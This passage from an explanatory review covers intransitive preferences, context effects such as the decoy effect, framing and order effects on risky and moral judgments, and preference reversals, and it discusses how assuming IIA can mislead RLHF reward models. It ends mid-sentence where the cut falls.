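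According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, Butler and Pogrebna found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of preferences. Birnbaum replied that their tests could not separate cyclic preferences from a mixture of rankings with errors. When he reanalyzed their data with his own model, he still found significant violations of transitivity, but they did not fit Butler and Pogrebna's explanation. In a later analysis of individuals, he found that most had transitive preferences and that 7 of 22 had cyclic preferences at least some of the time.

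### How common cycles are, and when they appear

The estimates depend heavily on the test. Under the triangle inequality test, one of Regenwetter and colleagues' 18 students and three of Tsetsos and colleagues' 21 participants had cyclic preferences. The figure is about a third under Birnbaum's model and in Ranyard and colleagues' comparisons. A fair range for tasks like these therefore seems to be between a twentieth and a third of people, with the upper end more likely if the triangle test misses mild cycles. Even people with a cycle usually rank many of the other options consistently. The rate in everyday choices is probably lower, because the experimenters picked options they expected to produce cycles.

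Cycles are most likely when each option is better in one respect and worse in another, and when the steps between options are small. Tversky tried three versions of his gambles on 36 new students. The cyclic pattern appeared in 13 students with the original set, 6 when he doubled the steps in probability, and 8 when he reduced the steps in the prize to 10 cents. In the experiment by Davis-Stober and colleagues, the ten most frequent cycles all came from the set of gambles whose prizes differed by $1.27, rather than the set with gaps of $3.13 or more. Time limits made no significant difference in that experiment, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite other studies in which neither age nor drinking alcohol had much effect.

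The way options are presented matters too. Tversky predicted in 1969 that people would evaluate each option as a whole if they saw the options one at a time, and would compare differences if they saw one attribute at a time. He gave the example of an election, where cycles should be more likely if the candidates debate one issue after another than if each candidate gives a speech covering every issue.

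*Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (*Psychological Review*, July 2026) supports this prediction with three experiments, including a preregistered replication. Each choice appeared on a single screen, so the order of presentation could not explain the results. Some participants still violated transitivity when tested with the method that Regenwetter and colleagues recommend, and two simple rules of thumb accounted for the violations. But choices were transitive far more often when the layout helped people combine the attributes of each option. *Violations of choice transitivity depend on “within-attribute” vs. “within-alternative” processes*, apparently an earlier report of the same work, reports more violations when the screen grouped the information by attribute than when it grouped the same information by option. A shopper who reads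 a comparison table line by line may therefore be more likely to make intransitive choices than one who reads a full description of each product.

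## How do the other options on offer change a choice?

The choices described so far were between two options. Adding a third option often changes how people choose between the first two, even if hardly anyone wants the third.

### Two conditions on larger menus

Write P(x|S) for the probability that a person chooses x from a menu S. Luce's condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), requires that for any two menus S and T that both contain x and y,

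P(x|S) / P(y|S) = P(x|T) / P(y|T).

The standard model with this property, which economists call the multinomial logit model, extends the Bradley-Terry model to longer menus. In it, P(x|S) is the strength s(x) divided by the total strength of everything on the menu. If x is twice as strong as y, people choose x twice as often as y from every menu that contains both.

Regularity is a weaker condition, requiring only that adding an option never raises another option's share, so P(x|S) is at least as large as P(x|S with z added). Luce's model satisfies it, because a new option only adds to the total strength. So does any mixture of rankings, because a ranking that puts x first on the longer menu also puts x first on the shorter one. A violation of regularity is therefore harder to explain than a violation of IIA, because it can't result from people just switching between rankings.

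The standard example is about buses. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its color. IIA keeps the odds of car to red bus at 1 to 1. Since the two buses are equally attractive, each of the three options gets a third of the commuters, so one commuter in six would stop driving just because a bus of a different color was added. More plausibly, half still drive and a quarter take each bus. The odds of car to red bus are then 2 to 1, which violates IIA, although every commuter has consistent preferences and regularity holds. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives a version with text, in which a chatbot guesses someone's favorite pet. Adding the answer "feline" to "dog" and "cat" shouldn't make anyone less likely to choose "dog".

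The economist Kenneth Arrow's condition of the same name applies to voting rules and requires a group's ranking of x and y to depend only on how its members rank those two. Suppose three annotators rank answer B over R over G, two rank R over G over B, and a rule orders the answers by their average win rate. With only B and R, B wins 60 percent to 40. When G is added, B still averages 60 percent, but R now averages 70 because it beats G every time. R overtakes B even though no annotator has changed how they rank the two. AI leaderboards based on mean win rates have this weakness, according to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026), whereas a count of the tasks on which one model does at least as well as another depends only on those two models. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), RLHF almost always produced the majority's favorite of two answers, but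 after a third was added, it almost always produced the other of the original two.

### Similarity, attraction and compromise

Psychologists call it a context effect when the other options on offer change a choice. *The elusiveness of context effects in decision making* (Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth) explains the three best-known ones with road bikes that differ only in weight and price. Suppose buyers split evenly between bikes A and B below, and a shop then adds one of the other three.

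| Bike | Weight | Price |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 kg | $1,600 |
| B | 11 kg | $1,000 |
| S, similar to A | 7.5 kg | $1,700 |
| D, worse than B | 12 kg | $1,100 |
| C, an extreme | 14 kg | $400 |

Each addition tends to help B relative to A. In the similarity effect, S takes some of the buyers who want a light bike from A. If A and S get 25 percent each and B keeps its 50, the shares match those in the bus example.

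The attraction effect, also known as the decoy effect, is stranger because adding an option makes an existing one more popular. Option D is heavier and more expensive than B, so there is no reason to choose it over B, but it is cheaper than A, so A isn't better on both counts. Few people choose D, but if the shares are now 58 percent for B, 38 for A and 4 for D, adding D has increased B's share, which violates regularity.

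In the compromise effect, adding C makes B the middle option, and C takes more buyers from A than from B, even though B is closer to C. If A and B each had 50 percent before C was added, the new shares might be 45 percent for B, 35 for A and 20 for C. These shares violate IIA but not regularity, which would fail only if B rose above 50 percent.

### How robust are the effects?

Huber, Payne and Puto reported the attraction effect in consumer choices in 1982. Researchers have since found it in children, monkeys, frogs, honeybees and even slime molds, according to *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025). But in 2014, two teams reported a series of failures to find it. Frederick, Lee and Baskin found the effect when numbers described the options, but not when they used pie charts, or photographs of apples and oranges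 in which the decoy was a moldy apple or a bruised orange. The effect also disappeared when they replaced numerical ratings of a television's picture quality with photographs of varying haziness. Yang and Lynn could not produce it with pictures or verbal descriptions. In one of their tests, people chose between Coca-Cola and Sprite, with a lesser-known version of one of them as the decoy.

Huber, Payne and Puto replied the same year that many of these tests did not meet the conditions the effect needs. People must easily see that one option beats the decoy, and they must not already strongly prefer one of the two non-decoy options. The second condition is a reasonable objection to the soft drink test, since most people know whether they prefer Coke or Sprite. But it also limits where the effect applies, because many everyday choices are between familiar things.

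Later experiments made the attraction effect look even more fragile. Spektor and colleagues describe a task in which people pick the largest of several rectangles. The effect appeared when the rectangles were close together in a row and reversed when they formed a triangle.

Hasan and colleagues tested which of these details matter, in a study whose design the journal accepted before they collected the data. They asked 1,996 people to choose among three versions of six products, such as paper towels and laptops, and showed another 297 people only the two main versions. A program randomly picked one of the two main versions as the target and added a decoy for it. Under IIA, people would therefore choose the target and its competitor equally often on average. They chose the target significantly more often in 23 of 24 combinations of format, layout and order, and about 1.5 times as often as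 the competitor overall. The effect was weaker with bar graphs than with numbers, and weaker when the competitor stood between the target and the decoy. Grouping the information by product or by attribute made no overall difference, contrary to an earlier study by Cataldo and Cohen.

This is strong evidence that the effect exists, at least for unfamiliar products with exact ratings. It doesn't answer Frederick, Lee and Baskin's objection about photographs, because a bar graph still shows exact quantities. The effect was also smaller for apartments, laptops and cars, whose ratings the team made up, than for two products taken from an earlier experiment that had found large effects.

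The ratio of 1.5 leaves out choices of the decoy, so by itself it tests IIA and not regularity. The target got 60 percent of the remaining choices. If people chose the decoy 5 to 10 percent of the time, as in earlier studies, the target's share of all choices was between 54 and 57 percent. Its average share without a decoy would be 50 percent, so regularity probably failed too, but by less than the ratio suggests. *Where are the context effects?* (Cai and Pleskac, 2023), a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, found that all three effects reliably changed relative shares, but that the attraction and compromise effects had only a weak influence on absolute shares. The evidence is therefore much stronger against IIA than against regularity.

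The effects may also depend on how long people think. In *Fast Then Slow*, Crosetto and Gaudeul asked people to find the option with the highest objective value, rewarded them for choosing quickly, and let them revise their choice. In the first seconds, people disproportionately chose the option that beat the decoy. As they revised their choices, the effect became much smaller or disappeared, and it lasted only when the options were equally good. This fits Huber, Payne and Puto's point about strong preferences. But Spektor and colleagues report that attraction and compromise effects get stronger when people have more time before a deadline. The two findings may be compatible if deadline studies capture only the early rise, or if people correct themselves mainly when there is a right answer to find. Because Crosetto and Gaudeul's task had an objective answer, it is weak evidence about choices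 such as which apartment to rent.

### Models without IIA

In Tversky's 1972 model, elimination by aspects, a person picks a desirable feature at random, with more important features more likely to be picked, and discards every option that lacks it. She repeats this until one option is left. Suppose a buyer choosing among A, B and S starts with "under 9 kg" half the time and "under $1,200" the other half. The first leaves A and S, which she then chooses equally often, and the second leaves only B. She therefore chooses A and S 25 percent of the time each and B 50 percent of the time, as in the similarity effect.

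The nested logit model gets a similar result by putting similar options in a group, or nest, and dividing choices first between groups and then within them. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 controls how much the options in a group count as separate. If the car and both buses are equally attractive, the probability of driving is 1/(1 + 2^λ). This is one third when λ is 1, as under IIA, and approaches one half as λ approaches 0 and the buses count as one option. Like elimination by aspects, the model satisfies regularity, so it can't explain how a decoy raises another option's share.

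Contextual logit models can. The version that Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, introduced has a number u(x,z) for how much the presence of z adds to the appeal of x. The total appeal of x on a menu S is

v(x|S) = the sum of u(x,z) over every other option z in S,

and the choice probabilities are

P(x|S) = e^v(x|S) / (the sum of e^v(y|S) over every option y in S).

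Suppose A and B have no effect on each other, so buyers split evenly between them. Adding D raises the appeal of B by 0.7 and leaves A unchanged, and D has a total appeal of −2.3. The exponentials of these totals are then about 2 for B, 1 for A and 0.1 for D, so B's share rises from 50 to 65 percent. Because each pair has its own numbers, the model can also represent preference cycles.

With a hundred options, this flexibility requires 9,900 such numbers, compared with a hundred strengths in Luce's model. *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* (2020) reduces them by attaching the effects to features such as price. *DeepHalo* (2026) uses a neural network and lets the modeler control which context effects it can represent.

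None of these models explains why D should help B. Psychologists usually start from comparisons between attributes, which can also produce preference cycles. In the multiattribute linear ballistic accumulator (MLBA), support for each option builds up over time, and the person chooses the first option to reach a threshold. Support builds at a rate that depends on how the option compares with each of the others, and comparisons between similar values get more weight. B beats D by only 1 kg and $100, so that comparison counts heavily in B's favor. A differs from D by 4 kg and $500, so that comparison counts for less.

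Hasan and colleagues point out that the original MLBA makes no predictions about order or format, both of which mattered in their experiment. The model has also had few hard tests. Cai and Pleskac found that nearly all studies use the same arrangement of options, though leading models make very different predictions about others.

### What happens when reward models assume IIA

Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers, so no third option can affect the choice. Xu and colleagues examined what happens when annotators pick the best of three or more. Suppose 60 percent of annotators prefer brief answers, 40 percent prefer detailed ones, and nobody cares which brief answer they get. If annotators choose from two brief answers and one detailed answer, each brief one gets 30 percent and the detailed one gets 40. A reward model based on Luce's rule matches these figures by scoring the detailed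 answer ln(4/3), or about 0.29, higher than each brief one. A language model trained on those scores will learn to write detailed answers, which most people like less. With one answer of each kind, the same annotators would split 60 to 40, and the brief answer would score about 0.41 higher.

Xu and colleagues prove that this can happen on any menu of three or more, both with a separate reward model and with DPO. With enough data, training fails if the popular kind of answer fills a larger share of the places, averaged over menus that contain both kinds, than the share of people who prefer it. For example, if the starting model writes brief answers 80 percent of the time, they fill about 66 percent of the places on mixed menus of four. Annotators choose brief answers from those menus only 60 percent of the time, less often than if they picked at random, so the reward model scores them lower.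 Training is therefore more likely to worsen a starting model that already suits the majority.

They also tested a real reward model on the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-4 simulated the annotators and chose a GPT-4 answer over a shorter GPT-3.5 answer about 70 percent of the time. After training on pairs, the reward model picked the preferred answer in around 70 percent of tests. After training on menus with three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer, it did so less than half the time. The test used one question and simulated annotators who were nearly indifferent between answers of the same kind, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how common it is.

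Some methods failed even with only two options. Inclusive learning aimed to make a language model express each view as often as people prefer it, and used the model's probability of writing an answer as that answer's strength. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer an idea that can be worded in 10 ways, and 40 percent prefer one that can be worded in 100. To match the 60 to 40 split, each wording of the first idea must be 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the second. The combined probabilities of the two ideas are then in the ratio 15 to 100, so the model expresses the more popular idea only 13 percent of the time. Longer answers usually have more possible wordings, so Xu and colleagues expected such methods to favor longer answers.

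They suggested converting each choice from a large menu into several pairs as a possible remedy. This doesn't help in the first example if only the winning answer is recorded. Each brief answer wins 30 percent of the time and the detailed one wins 40 percent, so the detailed answer still wins more of its pairs against either brief one. A complete ranking does help, because 60 percent of annotators rank both brief answers above the detailed one. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) describes how OpenAI collected rankings for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and converted them into all possible pairs. The problem was therefore mainly a risk for new ways of collecting feedback.

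Training on longer lists still commonly assumes IIA. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents the Plackett-Luce model as the extension of Bradley-Terry to rankings, and *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) uses it to train reward models for simulated robots. The model treats a ranking as a series of choices made by Luce's rule, in which the annotator picks the best option, then the best of the rest, and so on. If annotators rank all three answers in the example and break ties at random, the model gives each brief answer twice the strength of the detailed one. IIA is still false in this case, but assuming it no longer reverses the result.

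Tang and Feng trained language models with a choice rule that violates IIA. The probability of choosing an answer is proportional to φ^d, where φ is between 0 and 1 and d is the number of better answers on the menu. The odds between two answers therefore depend on how many others rank between them. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the best two of five answers, its answers beat a reference model's 53 percent of the time on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following. When they trained it on the pairs implied by the same data, its answers won 38 percent of the time.

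Dropping IIA probably didn't cause the improvement. A version that kept Luce's rule reached 48 percent, and the new rule helped at least as much when the training data contained only pairs, where IIA makes no difference. The labels came from a reward model that scores each answer separately, so they contained no context effects to learn. The new rule would also fail in the example with two brief answers, because it would rank the detailed one first.

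Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, found a related problem with ordinary pairs. When annotators disagree, standard reward learning ranks answers by their average win rate, so it violates Arrow's condition, as in the example of B and R. If an answer about art beats one about food more often than an answer about romance does, adding near-copies of the food answer can move art ahead of romance. In their experiment, GPT-4o mini played annotators with different tastes who compared descriptions of Paris. Romance scored highest at first, but art scored highest after near-copies were added to the data.

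Their remedy weights each answer by the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the data. A near-copy then splits the original's weight and leaves the other weights almost unchanged. In the experiment, the scores barely changed. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, mention later work by Hollender and Kraiczy that also reweights the Bradley-Terry objective and analyzes the effect of such copies. Procaccia and colleagues chose their example to show the problem and leave open how often near-copies distort real reward models.

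## Do wording and order change risky, social and moral judgments?

People often change their answers when options are reworded or the same questions are asked in a different order. Their answers should stay the same, because these changes, unlike adding a decoy to a menu, don't affect what they can choose. The size of the shift varies a good deal, and researchers disagree about whether the reworded options mean the same thing as the originals.

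### Risky choices

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that an unusual Asian disease was expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between program A, which would save 200 people, and program B, which had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent chose A. A second group of 155 chose between program C, under which 400 people would die, and program D, which had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent chose C, although C has the same outcome as A, and D the same as B.

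Tversky and Kahneman explained this with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. People who read the "saved" version start from 600 deaths and count survivors as gains, while those who read the "die" version start from no deaths and count losses. In both versions, each additional life matters a little less than the one before. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, gives the usual formula, in which value is proportional to the amount raised to the power of 0.88. Saving 600 people is worth only 2.63 times as much as saving 200, so a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth about 88 percent of the sure option. Among losses, 600 deaths are 1.43 times as bad as 400, so a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths is about 95 percent as bad as 400 certain deaths. The theory therefore predicts that the same person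 will choose the sure option in the first version and the gamble in the second.

In another of their problems, this pattern leaves people with less money. They asked 150 students to make two decisions together:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25 percent chance of gaining $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000

Most participants (73 percent) took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750. This second pair is better whatever happens, but only 3 percent chose it. When Tversky and Kahneman showed a new group the combined amounts, all 86 people chose the better pair. A version with real payoffs produced a similar pattern to the original.

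Later studies confirm the framing effect in the disease problem but find it about half as large. They usually measure it with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. For the Many Labs project, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues gave the problem to 6,271 people in 36 samples (*Investigating Variation in Replicability*, 2014). They found a d of 0.60, compared with 1.13 in the original study. The effect was significant in 86 percent of the samples, and it made little difference whether people took part online or in a laboratory, or whether they were in the United States or elsewhere.

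Kühberger's own 1998 meta-analysis of many kinds of framing task found a d of only 0.31. A 2018 update put it at 0.52 after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish significant results. A survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries found an effect of 0.61, on a scale similar to d. An effect of 0.60 is roughly the difference between 36 and 64 percent of people choosing an option. In *Online panels in social science research*, about a quarter of the workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk had seen the problem before, but the effect was no smaller for people with prior exposure.

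The most recent large replication, *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026), gave 1,697 American adults four problems each, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the standard wording, participants chose the gamble 24 percent of the time when the options mentioned gains and 48 percent of the time when they mentioned losses. This is a big shift, but the sure option remained slightly more popular even with the loss wording, whereas in 1981 the majority preference had reversed.

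### Does "200" mean "at least 200"?

The psychologist David Mandel objected that the two versions of the disease problem may not mean the same thing. Readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be, since the other 400 aren't mentioned. Likewise, "400 people will die" may suggest at least 400 deaths. A reader who interprets the statements this way has a good reason to choose the sure option in the first version and avoid it in the second. The descriptions of the gambles are less open to this reading, because they state what happens to everyone in both cases.

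Mandel tested this by adding the word "exactly". With the original wording, 58 percent of his participants chose to save 200 people and 26 percent chose the option in which 400 would die. With "exactly", the figures were 59 and 43 percent, so the gap shrank from 32 points to 16. But he had only about 38 people in each group, and the reduction was not statistically significant. In *Exactly*, Simmons and Nelson (2013) repeated the experiment with about 98 people per group and found a strong framing effect despite the added word. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had used "exactly" in class for years, and among his last 250 students, 63 percent chose to save 200 people for sure and 25 percent chose to let 400 die.

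A stricter test describes both options in full, for example by saying that 200 people will be saved and 400 will not. Earlier experiments of this kind usually found no framing effect, which seemed to support Mandel. But most had fewer than 100 participants for this comparison, while DeKay had 477. In his data, 25 percent of people chose the gamble when the full descriptions mentioned gains, and 35 percent did when they mentioned losses. This effect was less than half the usual size, but an "at least" reading can't explain it because the descriptions account for everyone.

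Which outcomes a description leaves out can matter more than whether it refers to saving or dying. When DeKay told people only that the sure option would save 200 and that the gamble might save nobody, they chose the gamble 11 percent of the time. When he told them only that the sure option would fail to save 400 and that the gamble might save all 600, they chose it 62 percent of the time. (His problems had the same structure but used different numbers.) Both versions used the word "saved", so they should have produced the same reference point. Prospect theory has no rule for such incomplete descriptions.

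DeKay's best-fitting explanation is that people respond to how good or bad each phrase sounds. "400 people will not be saved" sounds less terrible than "no people will be saved", and "200 people will not die" sounds less wonderful than "nobody will die". These differences could produce a small effect even with full descriptions. Some caution is needed because he developed this version of the theory after planning the study, but it also outperformed competing accounts of the same type on two earlier samples.

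Incomplete descriptions therefore probably explain some but not all of the standard effect. There is also evidence for reference points in animals, whose choices can't depend on wording. Kühberger describes an experiment in which starlings learned to expect either one food pellet or seven, and then chose between four pellets for certain and an even chance of two or six. Birds used to seven pellets, for which four was a loss, were more willing to gamble than birds used to one.

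The strength of the effect varies by setting. When real money was at stake, Kühberger and colleagues found the effect for medium payoffs but not for small ones, where people tended to gamble regardless of the wording. Kühberger also reports that health advice is about equally persuasive whether it is worded in terms of gains or losses.

### Social choices

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had students play such a game under one of two names. About two thirds of the students cooperated when it was called the Community Game, and about one third when it was called the Wall Street Game. Other students who knew the players had tried to predict who would cooperate, with little success.

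The names may not have changed anyone's preferences. Someone who wants to cooperate only if the other player does can have the same preferences in both games but expect more cooperation in the one called Community. In 2012, Ellingsen and colleagues also found more cooperation in a Community Game than in a Stock Market Game, but the difference disappeared when only one player had a decision to make, and when the players moved one after the other. In 2013, Dreber and colleagues found that names and labels had no effect in dictator games, in which one person divides some money and the other has no say. Both results suggest that the name mainly affects what players expect from each other.

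Dictators do respond to changes in what they are allowed to do. In an experiment by John List (2007), both players received $5 and the dictator received another $5 to share or keep. About 71 percent gave something. When dictators could also take $1 from the other player, 35 percent gave something, and when they could take all $5, only 10 percent did. Bardsley (2008) also found that people gave less when they could take. Cappelen and colleagues (2013) found a similar effect among Danish adults, even when it was clear who owned the money.

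Adding the option to take money changes the menu, like adding a third road bike, so a change in choice doesn't always show inconsistency. A dictator who switches from giving a dollar to taking one may have preferred taking all along. But a dictator who gives a dollar when she can't take anything, and neither gives nor takes when she can, has reversed her ranking of giving a dollar and giving nothing, which were both available each time. This may be because giving nothing looks selfish when the only alternative is to give, but restrained when she could have taken money.

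Klein and colleagues also repeated two old survey experiments on political questions. In the first, from 1950, Americans were more willing to admit communist reporters to the United States after saying whether communist countries should admit American ones. The replication asked about North Korea, or another suitable country when the survey was run outside the United States, and found an effect size (d) of 0.30, compared with 0.16 originally. The earlier question seems to remind people of fairness, a relevant consideration that they would otherwise have given less weight.

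The second experiment dates from 1941. When asked whether the United States should allow speeches against democracy, 62 percent of respondents said no, but when asked whether it should forbid them, only 46 percent said yes. The two answers are logically the same, though forbidding perhaps sounds more active than not allowing. The replication found an effect about three times as large, with a d of 1.96, so old framing effects do not always shrink when researchers repeat the experiments.

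### Moral dilemmas and the order of questions

In the best-known moral dilemmas, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, she can stop it only by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. People usually judge switching the trolley less harshly than pushing the man, but they judge switching more harshly than they otherwise would if they have just considered pushing. The order has less effect on how they judge pushing.

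Some philosophers have argued that professional training protects against order effects, a view known as the expertise defense. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) compared philosophers with other academics and with non-academics, and found order effects of similar size in all three groups. The cases included trolley problems, the difference between harming and failing to help, and moral luck, such as whether a drunk driver who kills someone is more to blame than one who gets home safely.

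The order also influenced which general principles philosophers endorsed afterwards. Those who judged the push first were more likely to treat the two trolley cases alike, and then to reject the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect. This finding is less secure than the one about individual cases, because it appeared for only some principles and the pattern was the opposite among non-philosophers.

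In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether expertise and time to reflect help philosophers resist the effects of order and wording. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Everyone judged two trolley cases and two problems like the Asian disease problem, one worded in terms of lives saved and one in terms of deaths. Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to think about other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. The philosophers were as susceptible to order and wording as the others. The delay didn't reduce these effects, and neither did familiarity with the problems, self-reported expertise on them, or having had a stable opinion beforehand.

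Fifteen seconds is a short time to consider a hard moral problem compared with the months a philosopher has when writing an article. The trolley answers were also ratings on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad, so the average could change without people changing their verdict. But the results count against the expertise defense because these cases are among the most discussed in the field. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), later studies have confirmed the results.

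### Do most moral judgments survive a change of wording?

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in total, that described the same moral options in positive or negative terms. Among experiments that showed each wording to a different group, the average effect was d = 0.50. Small studies with large effects seem to have inflated this average, and correcting for publication bias reduced it to 0.22. An effect of that size corresponds to about 55 percent of people approving of something under one description and 45 percent under the other.

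Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, one of McDonald's coauthors, is among the philosophers who use framing effects to argue against moral intuitionism, the view that some moral judgments are justified without any supporting argument. If someone approves of an act under one description and condemns it under an equivalent one, at least one of the judgments must be wrong. If this happens too often for what is at stake, the person's way of judging is unreliable and its results need independent support.

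Joanna Demaree-Cotton replied in 2016 that about 80 percent of moral intuitions do not change with the framing. As McDonald and colleagues point out, she based this on the difference between groups. Suppose 60 percent of one group approve of an act under the first description and 40 percent of another group approve under the second. If the second description only ever makes people less approving, 20 percent would change their answer and 80 percent would not. But the figures would be the same if everyone changed their answer, because the 40 percent who disapproved under the first description would approve under the second. That is far-fetched, but it shows that 80 percent is only the largest share that could be stable. Measuring the actual share requires asking the same people both questions, and only 19 of the 109 articles in the meta-analysis reported experiments that did.

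McDonald and colleagues also conclude that moral intuitions are less reliable than Demaree-Cotton suggested. Their corrected estimate doesn't obviously support this, since it is a difference of ten points and she started from twenty. Their objection to her reasoning is more convincing.

Even an accurate count of changed answers gives only a minimum error rate. If 20 percent of people give opposite answers to two equivalent questions, each of them is wrong at least once, so at least 10 percent of all the answers are wrong. The people who answered consistently may also be wrong both times. A low rate of change therefore removes one reason to distrust moral intuitions, but it doesn't show that they are reliable.

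### Asking the same moral question again

People also change their answers when the wording stays the same. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, the patients differed in years of life they would gain, number of elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, ability to work and weight. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions came up twice in every session, with the patients sometimes swapped from left to right and their features in a different order.

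The 52 participants included in the analysis gave their own usual answer more than 99 percent of the time on three questions where nearly everyone agreed, but only 86 to 88 percent of the time on three controversial ones. Two answers from the same person to the same controversial question would therefore differ about one time in five. Only five of the 52 were completely consistent on all six questions. An earlier study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that 8 to 20 percent of people switched sides when asked again about sacrificial dilemmas such as the trolley problem.

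Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the inconsistent answers. On controversial questions, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, and when the program asked them to confirm a decision, they went back less than 2 percent of the time. The number of differences between the patients wasn't decisive either, because one question that people answered almost perfectly had as many differences as the controversial ones. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's choices to estimate how much weight she gave each feature, then used those weights to score the patients. The closer the two patients' scores were, the less stable her answers tended to be.

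If a fifth of answers to hard questions change even when the wording stays the same, then finding that a fifth of people change their answers after a rewording does not show that the rewording had any effect. Experiments that measure framing effects in individuals therefore need a comparison group that sees the same wording twice. Random changes affect differences between group averages less, because changes in opposite directions tend to cancel out.

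It also matters for AI systems that learn moral preferences from surveys, which each person usually takes only once. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each participant's answers from each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80 percent of pairs. Models of different people, trained on all their sessions, agreed on 73 percent. Some disagreement is inevitable with so few answers per session. Even models of a simulated person who always followed the same rule agreed on only 89 percent of pairs. The gap of about nine points between real and simulated people suggests that real people also decided somewhat differently from one session to the next.

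The argument against moral intuitions is therefore strongest for hard cases. People do not waver over whether to give a kidney to someone who will gain more years of life, has waited longer and has more dependents. An intuitionist could reasonably rely on such judgments while distrusting close calls, but she would need a way to tell them apart. Hesitation is some guide, since people were slower when they gave an unusual answer. Confidence in one's own consistency is a worse guide, because the philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion were as easily swayed as everyone else.

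## Why do choosing, rating and pricing give different rankings?

People also contradict themselves when the options and their descriptions stay the same and only the kind of answer changes. Someone who prefers one bet to another should also put a higher price on it. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, designed pairs of bets for which people often violate this rule. In one pair, the safe bet offers a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1. The long shot offers a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. Both are worth about $3.95 on average. In the classic preference reversal, many people choose the safe bet but ask for more money to give up the long shot.

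### The original experiments

In the first experiment, 173 students chose one bet from each of six such pairs. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for. They chose the safe bet about half the time, and in 83 percent of those cases they put a higher price on the long shot. When they chose the long shot, they priced the safe bet higher only 6 percent of the time. On average, they priced the safe bets 7 cents below their expected value and the long shots $3.56 above it.

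Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether careless answers could explain this. Let p be the probability that a student truly prefers the safe bet, and suppose he makes random mistakes at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Let a be the share of cases in which both answers favor the safe bet, d the share in which both favor the long shot, and b and c the shares of the two kinds of reversal. The error rates then cancel out, leaving

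p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / [(a + d) − (b + c)].

The right side came to between 0.27 and 0.32 in the three experiments, but p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.25, so random mistakes of this kind can't account for the data, whatever their rate.

Fourteen other students played the bets for real money. They answered every question three times, and before the last round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers. Six of them put a higher price on the long shot every time they chose the safe bet, and five did so sometimes. In a transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, one student chose the safe bet all three times, but priced it at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. The experimenter interviewed 11 students and explained the inconsistency, if necessary by showing how a trader could exploit it. Nine changed at least one answer, and two insisted that their answers reflected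 their true feelings.

Lichtenstein and Slovic also found the effect among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), it persisted under stronger incentives and stricter controls, which the economists Grether and Plott had expected to eliminate it. If anything, it was more common when money was at stake. In most later experiments, people who chose the safe bet priced the long shot higher 40 to 80 percent of the time.

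### Wrong prices or cyclic preferences?

A reversal could mean that people's prices misstate their preferences, or that their preferences form a cycle. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, separated these explanations by adding choices between each bet and a sum of cash. Suppose a woman chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but prices the safe bet at $3.50 and the long shot at $6. She then chooses between each bet and $3.75. There are four possible results:

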